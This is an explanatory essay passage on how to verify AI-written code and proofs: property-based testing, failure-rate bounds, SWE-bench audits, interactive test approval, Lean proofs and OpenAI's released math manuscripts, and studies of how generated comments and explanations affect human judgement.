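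### Testing a property instead of an example

A careful user might test that the two-letter function returns "ta" for "tata", "aa" for "aaac" and "ag" for "agagtata". The faulty function passes all three tests, even the last, where the tied sequences happen to appear in alphabetical order.

A property-based test doesn't need an expected result for each input. The tester states a condition that every correct result must meet, and the computer generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For this function, the answer must have the highest count, and no sequence with that count may precede it alphabetically:

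```python
import random

def check(s):
    pairs = [s[i:i+2] for i in range(len(s) - 1)]
    answer = most_common_pair(s)
    top = max(pairs.count(p) for p in pairs)
    assert pairs.count(answer) == top
    assert not any(pairs.count(p) == top and p < answer for p in pairs)

for _ in range(100):
    check("".join(random.choices("acgt", k=4)))
```

The two assertions are postconditions, which are checks on a function's result. The last two lines apply them to random four-letter strings. The function is wrong on 138 of the 256 possible strings, so each random string has a 54% chance of exposing the fault, and the chance that ten all miss it is about 1 in 2,300. The string "gatc" from the previous section makes the second assertion fail. Libraries such as Hypothesis for Python generate the inputs automatically and, after a failure, search for a simpler input that still fails. Here that could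 be "caa", which contains "ca" and "aa" once each.

The main advantage over examples is that the tester only had to write down the rule about ties, without foreseeing that ties could cause errors. But the rule has to be complete. With only the first assertion, the faulty function would pass on every string. With only the second, a function that always returns "aa" would also pass on every string, since nothing precedes "aa" alphabetically.

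Which faults the test finds also depends on the generator. Every string above has four letters, so the test never reveals that the function stops with an error on strings of fewer than two letters. If the strings were thousands of letters long, exact ties for first place would be much rarer, and a test of a hundred strings might easily miss the fault.

### The failure rate after n passed tests

If the inputs are a random sample, a run of passes puts a limit on how often the program fails. Suppose it fails on a share $p$ of all inputs. The probability that $n$ random inputs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

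$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A program that has passed 300 tests could therefore still have a failure rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, a program that runs 10,000 times a day produces about a hundred wrong results daily. The limit means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that this program's failure rate is below the limit.

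The calculation assumes that the tester draws inputs independently and at random from those the program will receive in real use. Hand-picked examples and inputs that a model made up don't meet this assumption. Choosing inputs deliberately is often a better way to find faults, because a tester who suspects that the program mishandles ties can test them directly, but passes on such inputs can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

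It also assumes a reliable oracle. If the oracle detects only half of the wrong results, 300 passes put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of detected failures and about 2% on the true rate. If the oracle is based on the same misreading as the program, it detects none of the resulting errors, however many tests are run.

### Tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

The best evidence on how often tests are wrong comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies have used since 2024 to compare their models. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, which came with the project developers' fix. The model's change has to pass all the tests, some of which check that the problem is gone and others that everything else still works.

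In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow. They enforced details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentions, so a correct solution that calls it anything else fails.
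- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide. They checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One original change fixed three problems at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI's summary describes all 82 flawed tasks as having tests that reject correct solutions, while its detailed account refers more loosely to flaws "in test design and/or problem description". Narrow and wide tests alone affect 54.3% of the audited tasks. A strong model kept failing the audited tasks, so the share in the whole set is lower. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, the 82 would make up 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark, had put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. OpenAI had already cleaned the set by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

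Narrow tests can favor a model that has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release. It had probably seen the answer during training, so its pass is weak evidence that it could have solved the problem from the description. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and has since audited it in a similar way, according to the company's *Separating signal from noise*.

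Bad work can also pass tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models wrote between 2024 and 2025 for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

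The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those human-written changes, so METR expressed every result as a share of that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all attempts, their acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check. Other rejected changes failed to solve the reported problem or broke unrelated code, which the tests should have caught. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers normally revise a change after feedback, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of rejected changes may be different for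 current models.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where this had happened. OpenAI deliberately picked tasks where faulty tests were likely, which may explain why its audit seems to contradict this result. One task in 27 is also compatible with a true share of up to about 16%, by the same kind of calculation as the limit of $3/n$.

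### Asking the user about tests

The user is the best oracle for what the user wants, but few people will write a full set of tests before asking for a short function. TiCoder, the system that Fakhoury and colleagues built, has the model write the tests and the user judge them. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) describes an earlier version. The steps are:

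1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes many versions of it and many tests.
3. The system runs every test on every version.
4. It shows the user the test that best separates the versions and asks whether the expected result is right.
5. It discards the versions that contradict the user's answer, and may ask about another test.
6. It shows the remaining versions, together with the tests that the user has approved.

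To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many of the remaining versions pass it ($G^+$) and how many fail ($G^-$), and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\min(G^+, G^-)}{\max(G^+, G^-)}.$$

A test that half of the versions pass scores 1, because either answer would eliminate half of them. A test that every version passes scores 0, because approving it would eliminate none. In the underscore example, tests 1 and 2 both score ½ and test 3 scores 0. If the system shows test 2 and the user answers that its expected result is wrong, versions A and B are eliminated because both gave that result, and only the correct version remains. Test 2 had helped version A reach the top of the ranking because nobody who knew the requirement had yet judged the test.

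Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, who each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five versions of a function, exactly one of them correct, and participants had to say which, if any, was right. One assistant only displayed the five versions, another first asked participants to approve or reject two tests, and a third displayed the two test inputs and asked for the correct outputs. Participants could also run the code themselves.

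| | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct judgements | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mean time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 is statistically significant (*p* = .001), but the one from 0.40 to 0.64 is not. Both test-based assistants significantly reduced the reported load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

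This is stronger evidence than the LEAP study gives for live values, since every participant used all three assistants and the main effect is large. But participants had to pick the right version from a short list, and judging the tests correctly shortened that list to three or four, so part of the gain may come from having fewer wrong versions to choose from. Fakhoury and colleagues also selected tests that were sure to eliminate one or two versions. Every list contained a correct version, so the result doesn't show how often people would notice that a single piece of code is wrong.

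People also make mistakes when deciding what result a test should expect. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the expected result 0 approved it, but when the assistant asked participants to supply the result themselves, half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might not have caught the error if the test had wrongly proposed 3. On the underscore task, however, both tests proposed wrong results, and everyone asked to approve or reject them rejected them. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct version, and Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need a way to skip a question.

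To test the method on more problems, they replaced the user with a reference program that always answers correctly. GPT-4-32k's first suggestion was right for 67% of 427 short Python problems, rising to 82% after one approve-or-reject question and 84% after five. These figures are an upper bound because real users make mistakes. The abstract gives an average gain of 45.97 percentage points over all models within five questions. That seems too high, since the paper's own results for the version where the user supplies outputs average 33.5 points over seven models and two sets of problems.

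GPT-4-32k solved 81% of the same problems when it received all the benchmark's tests along with the request. So a model can be given the tests and still write code that fails them, which is a reason to run them.

### Why no procedure can check every program

Even perfect tests cover only some inputs. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every requirement, whether the program meets the requirement. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

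No checker can decide, for every program and every requirement, whether the program meets the requirement. If one existed, it could be used to decide whether any program P finishes. It would check a new program that runs P, ignores its result, and then returns 0, which meets the requirement "return 0" exactly when P finishes. Turing showed that deciding whether a program finishes is impossible for programs in general.

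The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs that particular programs are correct, and these are often feasible for short functions.

### How a proof checker works

A machine-checked proof starts from a formal statement, written in a language with exact rules. For the two-letter function, let $r$ be the result for a string $s$, and let $c_s(p)$ be the number of times that the sequence $p$ occurs in $s$. The requirement is that for every $s$ of at least two letters and every two-letter sequence $p$,

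$$c_s(p) \le c_s(r), \quad\text{and if } c_s(p) = c_s(r) \text{ then } r \le p \text{ alphabetically.}$$

This is the property from the random test, but it now covers strings of every length. The condition on length is there because the function stops with an error on shorter strings. The original request didn't mention shorter strings, so whoever writes the formal statement has to decide what the function should do with them.

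The proof can start by showing that after $k$ passes through the loop, the table `counts` holds the correct tallies for the first $k$ pairs. This is true before the loop starts, when the table is empty, and each pass keeps it true by adding one to the right entry. So the tallies are correct at the end. The last line returns an entry with the highest tally, which proves the first half of the requirement. The second half cannot be proved because it is false for this function, and anyone who tries will get stuck at the faulty line. With the repaired last line from the first section, both halves can be proved.

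A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions, or earlier results, regardless of who or what wrote it. A language model can write a proof by trial and error, and the checker will reject every attempt that contains a wrong step. This makes formal proof attractive for AI-written work, because the user doesn't have to trust the model to get the steps right.

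The user still has to trust several other things. The checker must be correct, so designers keep the part that accepts or rejects steps small. The proof must not rest on hidden assumptions. Lean, a widely used language for machine-checked proofs, lets authors mark a gap with `sorry` and fill it in later, so a reader needs to confirm that no gaps remain. For a proof about a program, the formal description of the programming language must also be accurate, and the code that runs must be the code in the proof. Above all, the formal statement must express what the user meant.

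### A proof of the wrong thing

Suppose someone formalises only the rule about ties: no sequence with the highest count may precede the answer alphabetically. For strings of lowercase letters, this function provably satisfies it:

```python
def most_common_pair(s):
    return "aa"
```

The proof is valid even though the function is useless. A subtler mistake would be to formalise the tie rule as "return the sequence that appears first". The original faulty function meets that specification on every string of two or more letters, so a proof would certify the fault as correct behaviour.

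Names and comments in a formal proof carry no more weight than the false comment about ties did. Lean accepts this line:

```lean
theorem riemann_hypothesis : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and `rfl` has Lean check that both sides come to the same value. The name refers to a famous open problem in mathematics, but Lean checks only the statement, so a person who cannot read the statement cannot tell what Lean has confirmed.

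With machine-checked proofs, people can read a short statement instead of a long proof, but they need to understand the formal language and every definition the statement uses.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture holds that equal spheres can fill at most about 74% of space, the density grocers achieve by stacking oranges in a pyramid. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* found no fatal error, but they could not certify the proof because it was too large for people to check completely.

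Hales then led a project to write out the proof for machine checking, which the team finished in 2014 using the proof checkers HOL Light and Isabelle. This removed the doubt the referees had left about the proof's correctness, at least for anyone who accepts the formal statement and trusts the checkers. The formal version is no shorter or more illuminating than the original, and it still depends on a mass of calculations that nobody follows one by one.

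### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

An AI model can produce mathematical papers much faster than people can referee them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from a model that it had not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

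Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, says that 300 main results come with Lean proofs, compared with 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Within days it had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

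They also point out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. How hard this is to confirm depends on the result. The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on a single line, where the real part is ½. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Its argument runs to 199 pages, but the formal statement is only nine lines long, and a number theorist can compare it with the claim in minutes. The statement uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues see little room for cheating there, and they report that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

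Other results have less support. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its argument relies on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. An error in either result could undermine the argument.

### Correctness without understanding

Results with sound Lean proofs and faithful statements have been verified before most mathematicians have understood the arguments. Many mathematicians regard this as a loss. AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies on releasing mathematical results, lists "the long-term prospects for deep human understanding of mathematics" as an urgent concern. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter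 after an earlier OpenAI result. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, they warned that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared a statement from a group that called OpenAI's October release a show of power rather than scholarship. The group urged researchers to stop working with the company and return to a science centred on human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

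The objection applies even if the theorems are true. Mathematicians read a proof to learn why something is true and to find methods they can use elsewhere, and a checker's certificate gives them neither. In an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs while stating that the arguments themselves were machine-generated. A company can vouch for a proof in this way without being able to explain it.

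A defender of machine-written proofs can reply that people may understand a proof later, since it remains available for study. This has happened in Go. Terry and colleagues recount that a move by the program AlphaGo surprised experts, who recognized it as excellent only after detailed analysis. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. The zeta function result already gives the reply some support. Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript presents its contribution as a way of making two existing methods compatible, which gives specialists a place to start, and that at least one follow-up paper has appeared.

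The reply is convincing for a famous theorem that many specialists will want to study in detail. It is much less convincing for the hundreds of lesser results, because each needs a reader with the right training and weeks or months to spare. A formal proof also records every step without marking the few that contain the main idea, and OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

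## Comments and plain-language explanations

A comment is much easier to read than a test or a formal proof, but nothing ensures that it is true. Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so the two-letter function from the earlier sections would behave the same if its false comment about ties were corrected or deleted.

### A second output of the model

When an AI system returns code with comments in it, a language model has written both. The comment is a second output, which can be wrong even where the code is right, and it may describe any of three things:

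- the request, or what the user asked for
- the intended method, or how a program for this task ought to work
- the code that the model in fact wrote

The request and the code usually agree, so the reader doesn't need to know which one a comment describes. According to the comment in the two-letter function, ties are resolved alphabetically. The request called for this, but the code doesn't do it. The LEAP participant who chose a suggestion partly because of such a comment mistook a restatement of the task for a description of the program.

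A comment may not match its code partly because a language model normally produces text from beginning to end. It writes the comment at the top of a function before the lines below it, so the comment can only be a plan. If the user asks for an explanation afterwards, the model can describe the finished code, but it may still describe the usual solution to the problem instead.

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's explanation misses a small change in the code. They changed one detail in a program, had a model explain the original and changed versions in separate sessions, and checked by hand whether the explanations revealed the change. One program had a function that returns the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element first. When the researchers made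 the function return the last element, GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest.

Researchers planted changes in 50 human-written programs to make 150 altered versions. GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of the changes, and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. Some explanations missed the change because they were true but too vague to show it. Since the changes were planted, these figures don't measure how often explanations of ordinary code are wrong. They do show that a fluent explanation can describe what the code resembles rather than what it does.

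### Four kinds of comment

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of comment on assertions. The distinctions also work for comments on functions. The invented comments below all describe the faulty two-letter function, assuming the string has at least two letters.

| Kind | Relation to the code | Example |
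|---|---|---|
| Exact | Matches it | "Returns the most frequent pair. In a tie, returns the one that appears first." |
| Over-specified | Adds a condition that the code does not meet | "Returns the most frequent pair, which occurs at least twice. In a tie, returns the one that appears first." |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a condition that the code meets | "Returns the most frequent pair." |
| Incorrect | Leaves out one condition and adds another | "Returns the most frequent pair. In a tie, returns the alphabetically earliest." |

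The string "gatc" shows that the over-specified comment is false, because every pair in it occurs only once. The under-specified comment is true, but the reader has to guess what happens in a tie.

All four labels describe how well a comment matches the code, but the code itself can be wrong. Here, the exact comment is the most helpful one for a user who remembers the alphabetical rule, because the words "appears first" contradict that rule and reveal the fault. The incorrect comment hides the fault. Once someone fixes the last line of the function, the two comments swap labels, even though nobody has edited them.

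### What a run cannot show

A run produces results, but it doesn't show what they are for. A comment can supply the purpose of the code, its assumptions, the units, and the reason for a choice. Here is an invented comment for `mean_weight`, the function that returned 3.33 for the weights "4.0", "6.0" and "5,0":

```python
# Mean weight of the parcels in one delivery, in kilograms.
# Assumes one row per parcel. Leaves out unreadable weights,
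# because the depot weighs those parcels again by hand.
```

From the comment, a reader can learn that 3.33 is in kilograms and that each row stands for a parcel, which the number alone doesn't show. The reader can also tell that skipping the row with "5,0" is intentional but dividing by three afterwards is a mistake. Here the comment helps with verification because it gives the reader an objective to compare the code with.

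Programmers normally get this kind of information by asking each other. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study with the software company JetBrains, lists difficulties of reviewing AI-written changes, including the lack of an author to ask about the reasoning or intent behind the code. A good comment could answer some of reviewers' questions in advance.

But a generated reason may be a guess. If neither the request nor the surrounding code mentions a depot, the model has no basis for the last line of the comment, and running the function would not reveal that the model made it up. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, found such a case among 540 comments that three models had written for Java methods. The method sets the compression format of an archive. According to the generated comment, the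 format can be any on the program's list, but the developers' own comment allows only four. Nothing in the code of the method or its class indicated this restriction.

Other comments contradicted the code given to the model. According to one, a negative parameter caused an exception, but the code returned the value "not a number". About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those from StarCoder, an open model. These rates are for older models. Readers may not notice such errors. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes one study in which students found generated explanations useful for understanding code, and another in which only 67.2% of line-by-line explanations were correct.

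Kang and colleagues also propose checking comments with a method they call document testing. A language model derives tests from the comment alone, and the computer runs them on the code. From the comment about alphabetical ties, the model might derive a test that expects "at" for "gatc". The function returns "ga", so the test fails. The user then knows that the comment and the code don't match, but not which one to correct. In their experiments, the share of tests passed was strongly related to whether a comment described the code accurately. None of nine existing methods for spotting inaccurate comments had shown a significant relationship. Document testing can check only what a comment says about behaviour, so it would not check the mention of the depot.

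### Comments and the readiness to use code

Comments also affect whether people use the code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem on their own. The programmers then received a solution from ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers measured how closely the final code resembled the solution, ignoring any copied comments.

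Participants who received comments used more of the solution, by about a third of a standard deviation (*p* = .027). Li and colleagues expected the effect to shrink with expertise, but found no sign that it did. They suggest that novices adopt commented code because they understand it better, and that experts may see comments as a sign of quality.

Every solution in this experiment was correct, so participants who used more of the code were relying on good code. The experiment did not test whether comments would make people equally ready to adopt faulty code, which would be over-reliance. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work by Börstler and Paech in which even poor comments made people feel that they understood the code better.

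### Judging assertions with and without comments

The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues did include faulty material. Some researchers hope that people can review a few short assertions instead of the whole program, but this only works if people can tell a good assertion from a bad one. The experiment tested whether 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could do this and whether comments helped.

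The study used 26 short functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Each function had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, taken from earlier output of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Each postcondition appeared in five versions, four with a comment (exact, over-specified, under-specified or incorrect) and one without, which made 260 items. Each participant received ten items, along with the function and a description of its purpose for each, and decided whether the postcondition captured the function's behaviour. Participants could assume that the function was correct.

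One function returns the sorted elements that two lists share, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion looks plausible but does not remove repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two and raises an error. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion for this function, 92% recognised it as correct, while only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one recognised that it was wrong.

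This was the widest gap for any function, but the same pattern held overall:

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rightly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Mean time when judged rightly | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Mean time when judged wrongly | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants detected 49% of the incorrect assertions, no better than random guessing. They could tell correct from incorrect assertions to some extent, since they accepted 74% of the correct ones and only 51% of the incorrect ones. But they had little idea when they were wrong, as their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models did not predict accuracy.

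Before the analysis, Kaufman and colleagues registered a prediction that comments would help, depending on their quality. They found no overall benefit. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment, although participants spent about 20 seconds longer on items that had them.

Under-specified comments were worse than exact ones, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (*p* = .037). The odds are the chance of a right judgement divided by the chance of a wrong one. With under-specified comments, 54.3% of judgements were right, so the ratio implies odds with exact comments of roughly

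$$\frac{0.543/0.457}{0.58}\approx 2.05,$$

or about 67% right. This is approximate, since the published ratio also adjusts for differences between participants and between items. Without any comment, 62.7% of judgements were right. Participants were nevertheless more confident with an under-specified comment (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99, *p* = .005).

The abstract attributes both effects to "low-quality explanations", but the reported differences concern only under-specified ones. The loss of accuracy is also less certain than the rise in confidence. It would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing three poor kinds of comment with the exact kind, while the rise in confidence would remain significant after a correction for comparing all four kinds with no comment.

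Under-specified comments mislead, possibly because everything in them is true. Someone who checks such a comment against the function's description finds no contradiction and may not think to look for what is missing. By contrast, an over-specified or incorrect comment contains something that can contradict the description.

The lack of an overall benefit also needs careful interpretation. The analysis used roughly 720 judgements, or about 144 for each comment condition, so it could easily have missed an improvement of five percentage points. The comments only restated the assertion in English, without giving a purpose, a unit or a reason like those in the parcel example. Half of the assertions were incorrect, probably a larger share than most programmers would meet in practice, and all the functions were short. The comments came from GPT-3.5-turbo and earlier generated data, although a newer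 model's exact comment would contain much the same information.

### How programmers looked for the fault

To find out why programmers missed incorrect assertions, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, all of which had exact comments. In 31 of the 50 responses, participants began with the description or the comment and then read the code to confirm what they expected. Many then compared the assertion with the function clause by clause.

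This works well when a clause is missing. One function had to check that three numbers were whole numbers, and a participant quickly noticed that the assertion didn't. It works badly on the function for common elements, where the incorrect assertion has clauses about sorting, membership in both lists and even counting. The error is in how these clauses combine, which only becomes apparent with an input such as 1, 1, 2.

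Participants did use such inputs, but mostly to confirm a fault they already suspected. They worked through a failing example in 18 of the 29 responses where they judged an assertion to be wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault. People in the main experiment may have caught more errors because they looked longer, but this result suggests they may instead have looked longer because they had already noticed something odd.

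Intuition played a part in 12 responses. Seven of these were wrong, accounting for most of the 11 wrong answers in the exercise. These counts are only a guide to what might be going on, because the exercise involved ten people and five functions, and the functions were chosen partly because the main experiment had shown large gaps on them.

### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give a general reason why explanations so often fail to improve people's decisions. Their argument concerns a person who receives a recommendation from an AI system, perhaps with an explanation, and then makes the final decision. It runs roughly as follows:

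1. The person and the system together can do better than either alone only if the person accepts good recommendations and rejects bad ones.
2. To do this, the person must be able to tell whether a particular recommendation is right.
3. An explanation helps with that only if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch.
4. Most explanations describe how the system arrived at its answer, which does not show whether the answer is right.
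5. Most explanations therefore don't improve decisions, and the exceptions are those that let people verify the answer.

Their main example is a system that reports that a maze has a way out, which the user can't confirm without solving the maze. If the system draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the system's answer but can't refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. By contrast, a system that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the enthusiastic phrases that influenced it. The highlights may accurately show its reasoning even though the review ends by calling the film terrible.

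The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Fok and Weld support it by pointing out that a wrong answer can have a plausible explanation and a right answer can have a bad one. They also list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In the five where, in their view, the explanation allowed verification, people with the system outperformed both people alone and the system alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three a recommendation with a confidence score had the same effect without any explanation.

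This is an impressive fit, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results had appeared. If a successful explanation counts as verifiable because it succeeded, no result could contradict the theory. They answer this in part with a prediction that an experiment could disprove. In their example, a user has to decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit won't help, because the user still has to examine the other two, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three will.

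The argument needs adjusting for code comments, because a comment describes the output itself, while Fok and Weld are mostly concerned with descriptions of how a system reached its output. An exact comment resembles the drawn path in that it replaces a page of code with a sentence the user can compare with the request. But a user can see whether a path crosses a wall just by looking at it, while confirming that a comment is exact requires reading or testing the code, which is the work the comment was supposed to save. People who can't read code, such as the business users in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), can only test it.

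On this view, an explanation of the two-letter function would be more helpful with an example: "In a tie, returns the pair that appears first, so 'gatc' gives 'ga'." The user can run the function on "gatc" in a few seconds and compare the result with the alphabetical rule. Most participants in the think-aloud study worked through a failing example only after they became suspicious, and this comment would give them one at the start.

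### Explanations beside the code

The third premise concerns a single decision, but an explanation can be useful in other ways. Fok and Weld expressly exclude debugging and the discovery of new knowledge from their argument, so a tool that teaches programmers something without helping them catch errors would not refute their conclusion.

*Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known result in favour of explanations. The tool it describes, also called Ivie, works with GitHub Copilot, which proposes code as a programmer types. Ivie sends each proposal to a language model, which divides it into meaningful parts and writes a brief explanation of each. For a single-line proposal, labels appear beneath its parts. For longer proposals, Ivie puts explanations of whole blocks in the right margin, and the programmer can point at a line to see its labels. For instance, when Copilot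 proposes a command that merges two tables with the setting `how='left'`, a label explains that the result keeps every row of the first table.

Thirty-two programmers, most of them graduate students, did two short image-editing tasks with a library that few of them knew, using Ivie for one and a chatbot inside the editor for the other. Afterwards they answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the function call that each task relied on. They got 90.2% right after using Ivie and 65.0% after using the chatbot, and rated the work with Ivie as less demanding.

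The difference is large, especially since guessing would score 50%. But the questions asked what the function and its parameters mean, which participants could answer by remembering a label. In a sample of sessions, 83.3% of the correct answers matched Ivie's explanation exactly, and 88.9% matched the chatbot's. So both tools gave the answers about equally often, and participants learned them better from short labels beside the code than from long replies in a chat window. Yan and colleagues did not test whether participants would notice a wrong function call or a false label. The researchers checked 100 explanations and found 97 correct, so participants rarely had reason to doubt them.

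Short labels can also be too vague. Ivie requests explanations of fewer than 15 words each. For the last line of the two-letter function, such a label might be "the pair with the highest tally", which is true and easy to understand but under-specified.

Still, learning may help programmers check code later. A programmer who has learned from Ivie what `how='left'` does could spot the wrong kind of merge a week later without an explanation on the screen. The experiment lasted an hour, so it could not test this.

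### Explanations for repair and review

Explanations can also help after someone has found an error. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared Python's own error messages with two kinds of rewrite by a language model: a short, practical one and one with more support for reasoning. Participants found the rewrites more readable and less tiring, especially the short ones. These advantages did not reliably lead to better repairs, even though the program had already failed and participants did not have to detect the error themselves.

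Language models gain a little more from explanations when they do the repair. In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025), a model summarised a faulty program, then used the summary to fix it. Summaries that addressed the error brought modest but consistent gains when the model had not produced the faults itself, though models still struggled to repair their own faulty code. The researchers supplied the faults, so the summaries helped with repair without helping with detection.

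Evidence from professional code review is thinner. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers could either read an AI-written review first or ask questions as they went along. They generally preferred to read the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show whether either arrangement helped them find more faults.

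An older experiment did measure how well people detect errors, and its results favour explanations. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) introduced AutoSD, a system that repairs programs and records how it reached each fix. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the fault, a debugger tests it on the running program, and the model uses the observed values to draw a conclusion and write a fix. Twenty students and professional developers each judged six fixes, half with this record and half without. Every fix had passed the test that exposed the fault, but a third were still wrong.

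Participants judged seven of the 12 fixes more accurately with the record and two less accurately. This result is encouraging but tentative, because each fix had only about five judges in each condition, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the record made no difference. Accuracy rose on both of the wrong fixes for real-world faults, which suggests that the record did not simply make people more willing to accept fixes. On one other fix, however, participants who answered wrongly had accepted the system's reasoning without much scrutiny.

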